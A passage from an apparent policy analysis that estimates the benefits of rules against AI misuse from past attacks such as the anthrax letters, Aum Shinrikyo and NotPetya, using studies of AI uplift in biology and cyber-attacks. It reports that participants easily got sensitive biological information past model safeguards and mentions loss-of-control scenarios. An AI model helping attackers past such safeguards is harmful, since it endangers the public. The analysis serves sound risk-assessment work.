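In June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the sect. Seven people died soon afterwards and an eighth in 2008. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. That attack killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability.

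The number of people injured in the Tokyo attack depends on the definition. About 5,500 people went to hospital, and the police later counted more than 6,000 victims. But only about fifty had severe injuries, and about a thousand had temporary vision problems. Many of the rest had little or no exposure and went to hospital because they were understandably frightened. An analyst who multiplied 6,000 injuries by the cost of a serious poisoning would overstate the harm many times over.

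No standard estimate of the monetary loss exists, so an analyst has to build one. At the $10 million value of a statistical life used here, the 22 deaths in the two attacks come to $220 million. If each of 5,500 hospital visits cost $5,000, which is a guess, they would add only $27.5 million. Lasting damage to eyesight and mental health could add much more but is harder to count. Payments to victims are a poor substitute for such an estimate. Under a 2008 law, the Japanese government paid ¥20 million for each death, or about $190,000 at the time. That is about a fiftieth of what a US agency would count for preventing one.

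The sect also had a biological programme, which is not known to have killed anyone. From 1990 its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in the city, and residents complained only about the smell. Years later, scientists found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless vaccine strain. The sect was wealthy, with estimates of its assets ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion. It had its own laboratories and members with graduate training in biology, chemistry and medicine, and the police largely left it alone for several years.

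Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum Shinrikyo members to find out why the programme failed. Danzig and his colleagues thought chemical weapons were easier for such a group to make than biological ones, and that a lack of hands-on experience explained much of the failure. They warned against assuming that the next group would fail in the same way.

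Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme would appear as zero in a list of attacks ranked by loss, or more likely not at all. But it is better evidence of what stops attackers than the anthrax letters, whose sender, if the FBI was right, was an expert with daily access to anthrax. The uplift from AI might be large if Aum's members lacked knowledge that a chatbot could have given them, but it would be smaller if they lacked laboratory practice.

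### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence used an update to a Ukrainian tax-accounting program to release NotPetya, data-destroying malware disguised as ransomware. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but reached at least 65 countries, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from a US government programme on industrial cybersecurity. It caused no known deaths. The shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx were among the worst hit.

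CyOTE, like almost every other source, puts the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. When the White House blamed Russia in February 2018, it called NotPetya the "most destructive and costly" cyber-attack in history but spoke only of billions of dollars. The $10 billion figure appeared that August in *Wired*, where Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed it as a White House assessment. Officials have never explained how they calculated it.

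Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, gathered 93 public estimates of the cost of 24 large cyber-attacks since 1998 and judged the White House figure of $10 billion the most credible for NotPetya. One alternative was $8 billion, which he had himself suggested in an offhand remark at an insurance workshop. The meaning of the $10 billion figure has changed as people have repeated it. *Wired* wrote "more than" $10 billion, CyOTE's analysts treat it as the estimate, and British officials, citing their budget forecaster, write "up to" $10 billion. All three versions seem to come from one assessment.

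Company accounts give a partial check on estimates of NotPetya's cost. The security firm Cybereason added up the losses companies reported to investors and reached $592.5 million, then $892.5 million once FedEx had reported, and $1.2 billion by the end of 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the real costs were likely to be much higher. A few months later, *Wired* listed six companies with combined losses of about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at Merck.

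These figures rose as companies learned more. In October 2017 Merck reported $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. It later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, about four and a half times as much. FedEx first disclosed $300 million, and Verisk, an insurance data firm, later found an impact of about $1 billion. Using these higher figures, the six companies lost about $3.4 billion, a third of the White House total.

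A company's lost sales can overstate the loss to society. If a hospital bought a rival's drug instead of Merck's, Merck lost the whole sale, but the public lost only to the extent that the substitute was worse or more expensive. Company accounts also leave out harm to other firms. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and two other economists found that the customers of affected companies lost about four times as much profit as the companies themselves. If that ratio held for the $2.3 billion on *Wired*'s list, the total would be over $11 billion, close to the White House figure. I find the match mildly reassuring, but it is partly luck, since competitors' gains would have offset some of the customers' lost profit.

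The insurance disputes provide limited evidence of the size of the loss. Merck's insurers refused to pay because its policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, an appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024 before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The judges were deciding whether the policies covered the attack, not whether $1.4 billion was the right amount, and Merck had an interest in a high figure. The food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million from Zurich and settled in 2022. Elgan (2024) traces a major shift in cyber insurance to the Merck case. As part of that shift, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude large state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, so insurers will probably hold less data on a similar attack in future than they did on NotPetya.

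Estimates of NotPetya's damage in Ukraine vary widely. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was there. That would be $8 billion, or about 7 percent of the country's economic output that year, but ESET was probably counting infected computers rather than financial losses. The usual estimate is 0.5 percent of output, or $560 million. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced that figure to a remark by the Ukrainian finance minister, who offered it as his "boldest" assumption. Johansmeyer thinks the loss may have been as low as $200 million.

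Johansmeyer also calls NotPetya a below-average cyber catastrophe. He puts the combined cost of such attacks at about $300 billion over 25 years, and concludes that the danger of a cyber catastrophe is exaggerated. Dividing that total by the 24 attacks in his 2026 dataset gives a mean of about $12.5 billion, which is more than NotPetya's $10 billion, although NotPetya cost more than 14 of the others. I think this comparison is weaker than his work on NotPetya itself, because by his own account eight of his 20 sources are popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and for ten of the attacks he had only a single figure or several copies of it. Even good figures for past attacks would not show a limit to what a future one could cost.

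### The select agent rules

Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act in 2002 in response to the anthrax letters and the attacks of 11 September. The Act requires laboratories to register before holding the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the US government calls "select agents", and requires the FBI to check the staff who work with them.

The department's 2005 analysis used the anthrax letters as its example of what the rule might prevent. It listed the deaths and illnesses, $23 million for cleaning one Senate office building, and the $5 billion in postal costs. Officials revising the rules in 2012 took their anthrax figures from it, although Schmitt and Zacchia had by then published a much lower estimate of the clean-up cost. Officials did not estimate in either year how likely another attack was or how much the rules would reduce the chance. They described the benefits without quantifying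 them and concluded that the benefits justified the cost.

The choice of figure would have mattered if regulators had gone further. To break even, such rules must prevent one attack every 500 years for each $10 million they cost annually if an attack costs $5 billion, but one every 55 years if it costs $550 million.

Registration also probably would not have stopped the attack that officials chose as their example. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the spores came from a government laboratory entitled to hold them and were sent by a scientist entitled to use them. The 2012 revision addressed this risk more directly by requiring laboratories to assess the suitability of staff before and during their work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax.

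### The food-defence rules

The Bioterrorism Act also covered deliberate contamination of food. In 2003 and 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required food factories and warehouses to register, importers to give notice before a shipment arrived, and firms to record where their food came from and where it went.

FDA economists wrote that they could not estimate the likelihood or cost of an attack, and so could not measure how much the rules would reduce either. They offered five past outbreaks, three of them accidental, as a guide to the possible scale.

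| Outbreak | Cause | Cases | Cost of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, United States, 1994 | Accident | 224,000 | $3.2 billion to $5.6 billion |
| Tofu salad at a Michigan festival, 1988 | Accident | 3,175 | $45 million to $80 million |
| Raspberries, United States and Canada, 1996 | Accident | 1,465 | $4 million |
| Restaurant salad bars, Oregon, 1984 | Deliberate | 751 | $11 million to $19 million |
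| Muffins and doughnuts, Texas, 1996 | Deliberate | 12 | $83,000 |

Members of a religious commune carried out the Oregon attack, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. Nobody died. The FDA applied the same cost per case, about $14,000 to $25,000, to both the attack and the ice cream outbreak. Its estimate for the ice cream outbreak was almost 300 times as high because almost 300 times as many people fell ill.

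The FDA sensibly used accidents because few deliberate contaminations were on record. Accidents show how far contaminated food can travel through the supply chain before anyone notices, and an attacker could exploit the same chain. They don't show how often people will attempt an attack, and the FDA didn't claim that they did.

These rules would not easily have prevented either of the deliberate attacks. The Oregon attackers struck restaurants, which the law exempts from registration. In Texas, a hospital laboratory worker poisoned colleagues with bacteria that matched the laboratory's own stock, a problem for the select agent rules to address, if any rules could. The FDA's case was strongest for the contaminated ice cream, where better records might have helped investigators find and recall the product sooner. But the agency did not estimate how many illnesses faster tracing would have avoided,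 so its analysis gave a range of losses and no benefit to compare with the cost.

### The UK cyber bill

British officials had far more data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is the impact assessment for a bill that extends security and incident-reporting duties to companies such as data centres and firms that run other organisations' IT. Officials estimated that the measures they could price would cost £1.19 billion over ten years, but they put no money value on the benefits.

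Officials did try to show the scale of the benefits. The consultancy KPMG had estimated for the department that a significant cyber-attack costs a British business £194,729 on average, and that such attacks cost the economy £14.7 billion a year. The average for a large firm in the information sector was £1.1 million per attack. Officials divided the annual cost to IT providers and data centres, £120 million, by that £1.1 million, and found that the bill would have to prevent 109 attacks a year to cover its cost to these firms. When they varied the cost of an attack by 20 percent either way, the number ranged from 91 to 136.

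They added, for context, that 6,000 large British businesses had experienced breaches or attacks in 2024. The comparison makes preventing 109 attacks look too easy, because the 6,000 includes businesses whose breaches or attacks were trivial, while the bill must prevent 109 attacks costing £1.1 million each among only 852 firms. In the department's own survey figures, about 70 percent of medium and large businesses report a breach or attack in a year, and about a fifth of businesses that report one suffer a bad outcome, such as losing money or data. For 852 firms, those figures suggest roughly 120 bad outcomes a year. The bill would have to prevent about nine in ten of them, and most of them probably cost less than £1.1 million.

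The bill would cost the companies that remotely control large amounts of electrical demand £5 million a year. At £436,443 an attack, it would have to prevent about 11 attacks a year to cover that cost. There are 11 such companies, so it would have to prevent an average of about one attack a year at each.

The bill may still be worth its cost, because an attack on one of these companies mostly harms other people. Elsewhere in the assessment, officials cite an estimate that an attack on London's electricity distribution network could cost the economy £20.6 million to £111.4 million. Preventing one such attack every four to 22 years would cover the £5 million annual cost of compliance. Both calculations use published figures and the same compliance cost, but their results differ widely because the second counts the city's losses instead of the company's.

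The department's main example of a real attack was the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Synnovis lost an estimated £32.7 million, and hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. One of the hospital trusts later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Officials gave the company's loss but didn't price the postponed appointments, and they left Synnovis out of the break-even calculation. If they had used its £32.7 million loss in place of the £1.1 million average, the bill would have needed to prevent four attacks a year to break even instead of 109.

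The assessment describes NotPetya, without naming it, as a 2017 ransomware attack that cost the world up to $10 billion. Officials cited it to support letting ministers order companies to take security measures when national security is at stake. The example suits this power better than the American examples suit their rules. Earlier malware, WannaCry, had exploited the same weakness in Windows in May 2017 and caused about $4 billion in losses, yet according to Columbia SIPA (2022) millions of systems still lacked the update that fixed it. A minister with the new power could have ordered essential services to install the update in the weeks between the two attacks, though this would not have protected every computer. But officials put no monetary value on the power and did not use the $10 billion in any calculation.

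They explained that they could not estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent because there was too little evidence on how many its predecessor, in force since 2018, had prevented. One reason is that companies reported only 13, 12 and 22 incidents under the old rules in 2019, 2020 and 2021, since few attacks met the definition of a reportable incident. The new bill widens that definition. The incident reporting in the example rule would likewise be valuable partly because it would give later analysts a record to work from. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) rated an earlier version of the assessment fit for purpose.

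### What past attacks leave out

The three episodes are too few to estimate a frequency. The anthrax letters are the only deadly bioterrorist attack on the United States in the past fifty years. If such attacks occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from one in nine years to one in 2,000. Two analysts who agreed on the cost of an attack and on how much a rule would help could therefore use this record to reach annual benefits that differ by a factor of about 200. Cyber-attacks on the scale of Synnovis are common enough to estimate a frequency, but those on the scale of NotPetya are not.

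These figures cover only attacks that happened. Plots that the police stopped, and attempts that failed as Aum's did, have no loss to record, though they are evidence of how many people want to do harm and what hinders them. But analysts remember the anthrax letters and NotPetya because they were costly, so an average over famous attacks overstates the cost of an ordinary one. Johansmeyer's dataset has this bias by design, since it includes only attacks that cost at least $800 million.

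These precedents differ most from the feared scenarios in size. The anthrax letters killed five people, and even the health department's figure for their cost is $5 billion. A pathogen that killed a million Americans would cost 2,000 times as much, or $10 trillion, counting only the lives lost at $10 million each. Past cyber-attacks come closer to the scenarios but still fall well short. Lloyd's of London commissioned one study of an attack that blacks out the north-eastern United States, with losses from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and another of an attack on the global financial system that costs $3.5 trillion over five years, or 350 times the White House figure for NotPetya. Johansmeyer doubts both estimates because they extrapolate from so little data. Britain's budget forecaster has a more modest scenario, reported in SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to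 parliament* (2025), in which an attack on critical infrastructure adds more than £30 billion to government borrowing. That is still about four times NotPetya's worldwide cost, and it would fall on one country.

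## Turning a past attack's cost into the benefit of an AI rule

An analyst who knows what a past attack cost still has to work out how often such attacks happen, how much AI adds to them, and how much of that addition a rule would stop. The benefit of a rule against misuse is the product of four terms:

yearly benefit = attacks per year without AI × proportional increase due to AI × share of that increase the rule prevents × loss per attack

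Suppose that without AI one large attack would happen every ten years and cost $10 billion, the White House's figure for NotPetya. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. If AI makes such attacks 50 percent more frequent, the expected loss rises by $500 million a year. If the example rule prevents 20 percent of that increase, its benefit is $100 million a year, a third of its $300 million cost. If AI doubles the number of attacks and the rule prevents 30 percent of the extra attacks, the benefit is $300 million a year, which equals the rule's cost.

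Only the extra attacks count toward the rule's benefit. Applying the 20 percent to the whole $1.5 billion, which includes attacks that would have happened anyway, would triple the estimated benefit and make the rule seem to pay for itself.

The frequency and the loss come from the record of past attacks. Most of that record predates capable chatbots, so it suits the frequency term, which describes a world without AI. The increase due to AI has to come from experiments or expert judgement. There is almost no evidence on the share the rule would prevent.

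The formula also assumes that AI changes only the number of attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars outside the great powers could contribute to catastrophic terrorism, splits expected harm into the number of attempts, their success rate and the severity of the result. It rates a higher success rate as highly likely once AI capabilities spread, and greater severity as a "realistic possibility", which on the British intelligence scale means a little under even odds. Because these factors multiply, if AI led to 20 percent more attempts, a 25 percent higher success rate and 10 percent more damage per successful attack, expected harm would rise by 65 percent, which the analyst would use as the AI term.

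### Which term moves the result most

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the benefit, so the term the analyst knows least about adds the most uncertainty to the result. The table changes one term at a time and holds the others at the values that gave $100 million. The range for frequency is the 95 percent interval for deadly bioterrorist attacks on the United States. The range for the AI term comes from a laboratory trial, with its lower end cut off at zero. The loss ranges from the low estimate for the anthrax letters to the figure for NotPetya, and the range for the share prevented is a guess.

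| Term | Value in the example | Range | Benefit, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without AI | One in 10 years | One in 2,000 years to one in 9 | 0.5 to 111 |
| Increase due to AI | 50% | None to 162% | 0 to 324 |
| Share prevented | 20% | 5% to 50% | 25 to 250 |
| Loss per attack | $10 billion | $550 million to $10 billion | 5.5 to 100 |

Varying the frequency changes the result by a factor of more than 200, almost entirely by lowering it. Only the AI term can raise the benefit above the rule's cost by itself, and it can also reduce the benefit to zero.

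The choice of precedent matters even more, because it sets both the frequency and the loss. If an attack like the anthrax letters happens once in fifty years and causes $550 million in losses, the expected loss is $11 million a year. If AI adds 50 percent to that loss and the rule prevents a fifth of the increase, the benefit is $1.1 million a year. Johansmeyer's total for large cyber-attacks, about $300 billion over 25 years, gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year and, under the same two assumptions, a benefit of $1.2 billion a year. The roughly thousandfold difference comes entirely from the choice of precedent. Johansmeyer's total rests on weak sources, but a tenth of it would still give a benefit more than a hundred times the anthrax-based figure.

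Frequency and loss also have to describe the same kind of attack. Ransomware attacks like the one on Synnovis are common, but NotPetya happened once, so combining the frequency of the first with the loss from the second would assume a new NotPetya every few weeks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), a method for scoring how dangerous a model's biological advice is, has a milder version of this problem. It weights each successful attack by casualties from past biological weapons, but its yearly rate is the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30, and most mass murderers have shown no interest in pathogens. The method also multiplies by the chance that each step of the model's advice works, which lowers the total but doesn't correct the starting rate.

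### What AI adds to a biological attack

Early studies compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants that found at most a mild gain, too small to be statistically significant. In a RAND exercise with 45 participants, described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), teams with a model did not write significantly better attack plans. Both studies tested planning on paper, with models now several generations old.

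The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial in a working laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

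Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The trial found no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

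The models looked somewhat better on single tasks. People who had them succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, their success rate was 69 percent, against 55 percent for people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula, a 42 percent increase gives the example rule a benefit of $84 million a year. The top of the interval gives $324 million. The bottom gives minus $52 million, because the models would then hinder attackers and restricting them would do harm.

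A gain in laboratory tasks may lead to a smaller gain in attacks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records about this trial, and asked what would follow if a later trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median answer was that the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year. A 400 percent gain in the laboratory therefore corresponded to an increase of about 130 percent in the chance of an outbreak. If smaller gains shrank in the same proportion, the 42 percent would become about 14 percent, and the benefit of the example rule would fall to $28 million.

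The same calculation gives a much larger benefit with a different experiment. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted. The study had only 57 participants and involved no laboratory work. Using its accuracy ratio as the AI term gives a benefit of $632 million.

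*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) helps explain why the two experiments should not be interchangeable. It treats an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker using the internet finds a workable plan 40 percent of the time and succeeds at the laboratory work 1 percent of the time. The overall chance is 0.4 percent. A model that made planning certain would raise it to 1 percent, two and a half times as high, which is the most that better planning could achieve. If planning already succeeded 80 percent of the time, better planning could raise the overall chance by at most a quarter. A large gain in accuracy on computer problems can therefore come with only a small gain in completed attacks if the laboratory work stays hard.

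It may not stay so hard. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model, so the low success rate was not only a failure of hands-on skill, as it had seemed. Of the 29 who had a sound plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so they expect a repeat of the trial could show more uplift.

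Machines may also take over some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that AI companies use to measure biological capabilities, one OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. An attacker would need such a robot, so for now this is more relevant to well-funded groups than to lone novices.

In an impact assessment written today, a range of zero to 160 percent is defensible for the AI term in biology. The lower half of that range has better evidence only because nobody has published a comparable trial with newer models.

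### Expert forecasts in place of measurements

Surveys of specialists can supply some of the missing terms. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median rose to 1.25 percent when the experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that developers kept their models closed and hard to trick, and that the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

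Using these medians, the formula starts with 0.003 epidemics a year without AI, which AI increases by 317 percent, and safeguards prevent 89 percent of that increase. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. Multiplying these figures gives a benefit of $8.5 billion a year, 28 times the cost of the example rule. However, the main calculation under the 2003 Circular A-4 covers only Americans. If the deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, the benefit would fall to about $340 million, barely above the rule's cost.

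I would not put either figure in an assessment's main table. The safeguards include closed models and DNA screening, which the example rule does not require. The 1.25 percent also depends on a capability far beyond that found in the laboratory trial, in which one person in twenty completed a simpler set of tasks.

The experts' estimates could be wrong in either direction, because experts have overestimated how much models help novices and underestimated the models' own abilities. Before the trial's results were known, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 27 percent of novices with models to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and the virologists expected 40 percent. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most of the experts in the earlier study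 expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

### What AI adds to a cyber-attack

Cyber-attacks are frequent enough that analysts can build a baseline from data, and SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has published the most detailed attempt to estimate how AI changes such a baseline. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss in dollars.

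The team took the baseline from police, government and industry data that mostly predate the wide use of AI by criminals. They then asked what would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 security experts invited gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for all nine scenarios the team used a language model playing five different experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, compares the reliance on expert estimates to practice in the nuclear power industry.

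With AI as capable as it was in late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. They fell for espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the method. A few extreme attacks pull up the average loss, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even when the typical case stays the same. The lower espionage estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

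The scenario that both groups estimated is more useful for judging how far to trust the numbers. In it, the human experts expected larger increases in total loss than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If an analyst's AI term were 50 percent based on one group's estimates and 500 percent based on the other's, the example rule's benefit would be $100 million or $1 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models also assume that attackers have full, unrestricted access to the AI, so they don't estimate the share of harm a rule would prevent.

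### The share a rule prevents

Outside testing prevents an attack only if the testers notice that a model is dangerous, the developer then acts on the finding, and the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. If the chances of these three conditions are 70, 70 and 40 percent, the rule prevents about 20 percent of the increase, the figure used in the example. These percentages are guesses, but listing them separately lets critics dispute each one.

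The availability of other models is probably the weakest part of the estimate. People can keep using a model they have downloaded, whatever a later rule requires of new ones. A trial of a new model should therefore compare it with the best model already available, but most compare it with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Those using Beam scored lower. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection notes that the result is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. An agency could require developers to run the same comparison with more people.

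In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards that developers had already adopted. This suggests that a rule has plenty of room to improve on voluntary practice, but that merely making those safeguards compulsory would prevent very little.

### Whether the precedents transfer to AI

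If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he didn't need a chatbot to do it. The AI term for an attacker like him is therefore close to zero, and so is the benefit of a rule for AI developers. NotPetya raises a similar problem, because Russian military intelligence had skilled programmers and could have used its own models or ones already in circulation. Of the example rule's three requirements, only the one on security might matter to such an attacker, because a state that steals a developer's best model can remove its safeguards.

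A defender of these precedents can answer that the loss depends mostly on the weapon and the target. Decontaminating a postal building costs the same whoever posted the letter, and a shipping company loses the same sales whether a state or a criminal gang wiped its computers. This seems right to me, so the analyst can apply the past loss to a new attacker even when the frequency and the AI term don't apply. The analyst then needs separate evidence that AI would enable people to carry out such an attack who otherwise couldn't.

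AI might have made that difference for Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks failed. But the formula works badly here, because any percentage increase on zero successful attacks is zero. The analyst has to start from attempts instead. Suppose one group like Aum tries every ten years, its chance of success without AI is 1 percent, and AI raises that to 3 percent. If success would kill 100,000 people, AI adds $2 billion a year in expected loss, and a rule that prevents a fifth of it is worth $400 million a year. That exceeds the rule's cost, but the inputs are invented.

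The past attacks with a known cost mostly involved attackers who already had the expertise, and there is no cost figure for the attackers AI could help most. An analyst who uses only attacks with a known cost will therefore tend to pick the cases where AI matters least.

It is hard to say how much AI would have helped Aum. Danzig and his colleagues blamed Aum's failures on a lack of hands-on experience, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI gave little help with hands-on work. But the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates, while some of Aum's members had graduate training. People with some training can ask better questions and notice bad advice, so the sect might have gained more than the novices did. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also suggests that some failures that look like clumsiness are failures of planning, which newer models are better at correcting.

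### Understating the loss and overstating the frequency

An analyst who relies on past attacks can underestimate the expected loss when losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 billion each and the other costs $1 trillion, for an average of about $11 billion. A record of three attacks would contain no extreme case 97 percent of the time, so the analyst would usually estimate the loss at $1 billion and the rule's benefit at an eleventh of its true value.

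Johansmeyer's doubts about extrapolated cyber losses apply here too, because allowing for a fat tail can be used to justify any number. That is a fair objection to replacing the observed loss with an imagined one, but it is weaker if the analyst keeps the observed loss as a minimum and adds the extreme case on a separate line with its own probability, so that readers can see how much of the benefit depends on it. In the example above, the extreme case accounts for about 90 percent of the average loss.

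A vivid precedent can also make attacks seem more frequent than they are. Officials tend to write rules soon after an attack, and an official looking back ten years from 2002 would have counted one deadly anthrax attack. The count over the past fifty years is still one. With the other terms of the example unchanged, using a rate of one attack in fifty years instead of one in ten cuts the benefit from $100 million to $20 million. The analyst can limit this error by choosing the period before looking at the events and by counting the years without attacks.

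The baseline for any AI rule should use the frequency of attacks with existing precautions in force, such as the select agent rules and police action against plotters. Supporters of a rule can argue that these precautions partly explain the years with few or no attacks, so those years do not show how often people would attack if governments relaxed. But the precautions are still in place, so this argument does not justify a higher baseline frequency. The better argument for a higher frequency is that AI has changed who can attack, but that effect belongs in the AI term. An analyst who also raises the baseline frequency for this reason counts the effect of AI twice.

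## Break-even analysis when the probability is unknown

An analyst who can't defend a figure for how often an event would happen, or for how much AI adds to that frequency, can start from the cost of the rule instead. Dividing the rule's annual cost by the loss from one event gives the number of events the rule must prevent each year to pay for itself. The analyst then asks whether such a rule could plausibly prevent that many.

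OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 recommends this calculation for rules whose main benefits an agency can't express in money. The agency asks "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. OMB offers the answer as one of several aids to judgement. *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, likewise leaves the final decision to the president and his appointees. Sunstein seems willing to let the threshold decide nearly every case in which uncertainty prevents a full calculation.

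### Thresholds for the example rule

The example rule costs $300 million a year. If the event is a cyber-attack as costly as NotPetya, at $10 billion, the rule must prevent 0.03 attacks a year to break even, or about one every 33 years. If the event is a loss of control that kills a million people, the loss is $10 trillion at $10 million per life, and the rule must cut the yearly probability by 3 in 100,000.

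| Event | Loss | Events to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, low estimate | $550 million | One every 22 months |
| Anthrax letters, health department's figure | $5 billion | One every 17 years |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | One every 33 years |
| Pathogen that kills 100,000 Americans | $1 trillion | One every 3,300 years |
| Loss of control that kills a million people | $10 trillion | One every 33,000 years |

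The method is most useful in cases like the first row. There has been one deadly anthrax attack in fifty years, far below the break-even rate of one every 22 months, so attacks of that size alone could not justify the example rule, whatever one believes about AI.

Only the attacks that AI adds count toward the NotPetya threshold, so it is harder to meet than it looks. Under the earlier figures, AI adds 0.05 such attacks a year, so the rule would have to stop 60 percent of them to break even, three times the share assumed earlier.

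For loss of control, the threshold is also the smallest risk that could justify the rule. Someone who puts the yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 needs to believe the rule removes at least 3 percent of it to justify it. At 1 in 10,000, the rule must remove at least 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the probability is below 3 in 100,000 should reject the rule even if it would work perfectly, unless it also prevents other harms.

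The $10 trillion figure counts deaths worldwide. The 2003 Circular focuses on Americans, so under it a million deaths spread evenly across the world's population would count as a loss of only $400 billion, and the threshold would be 25 times as high, at 75 in 100,000.

Uncertainty about the cost matters much less. If the rule costs $220 million a year and does not delay new models, it must prevent one attack as costly as NotPetya every 45 years to break even. If it costs $567 million a year, with a month's delay to each model, it must prevent one every 18 years.

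### Airport body scanners

The best-documented use of the method comes from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that runs US airport checkpoints. The TSA began using body scanners in 2008 without first asking for public comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued, and in 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the TSA to put the policy through the normal rulemaking process. The TSA's 2013 proposal contained no break-even threshold, but commenters asked for one and the agency added it to the final rule.

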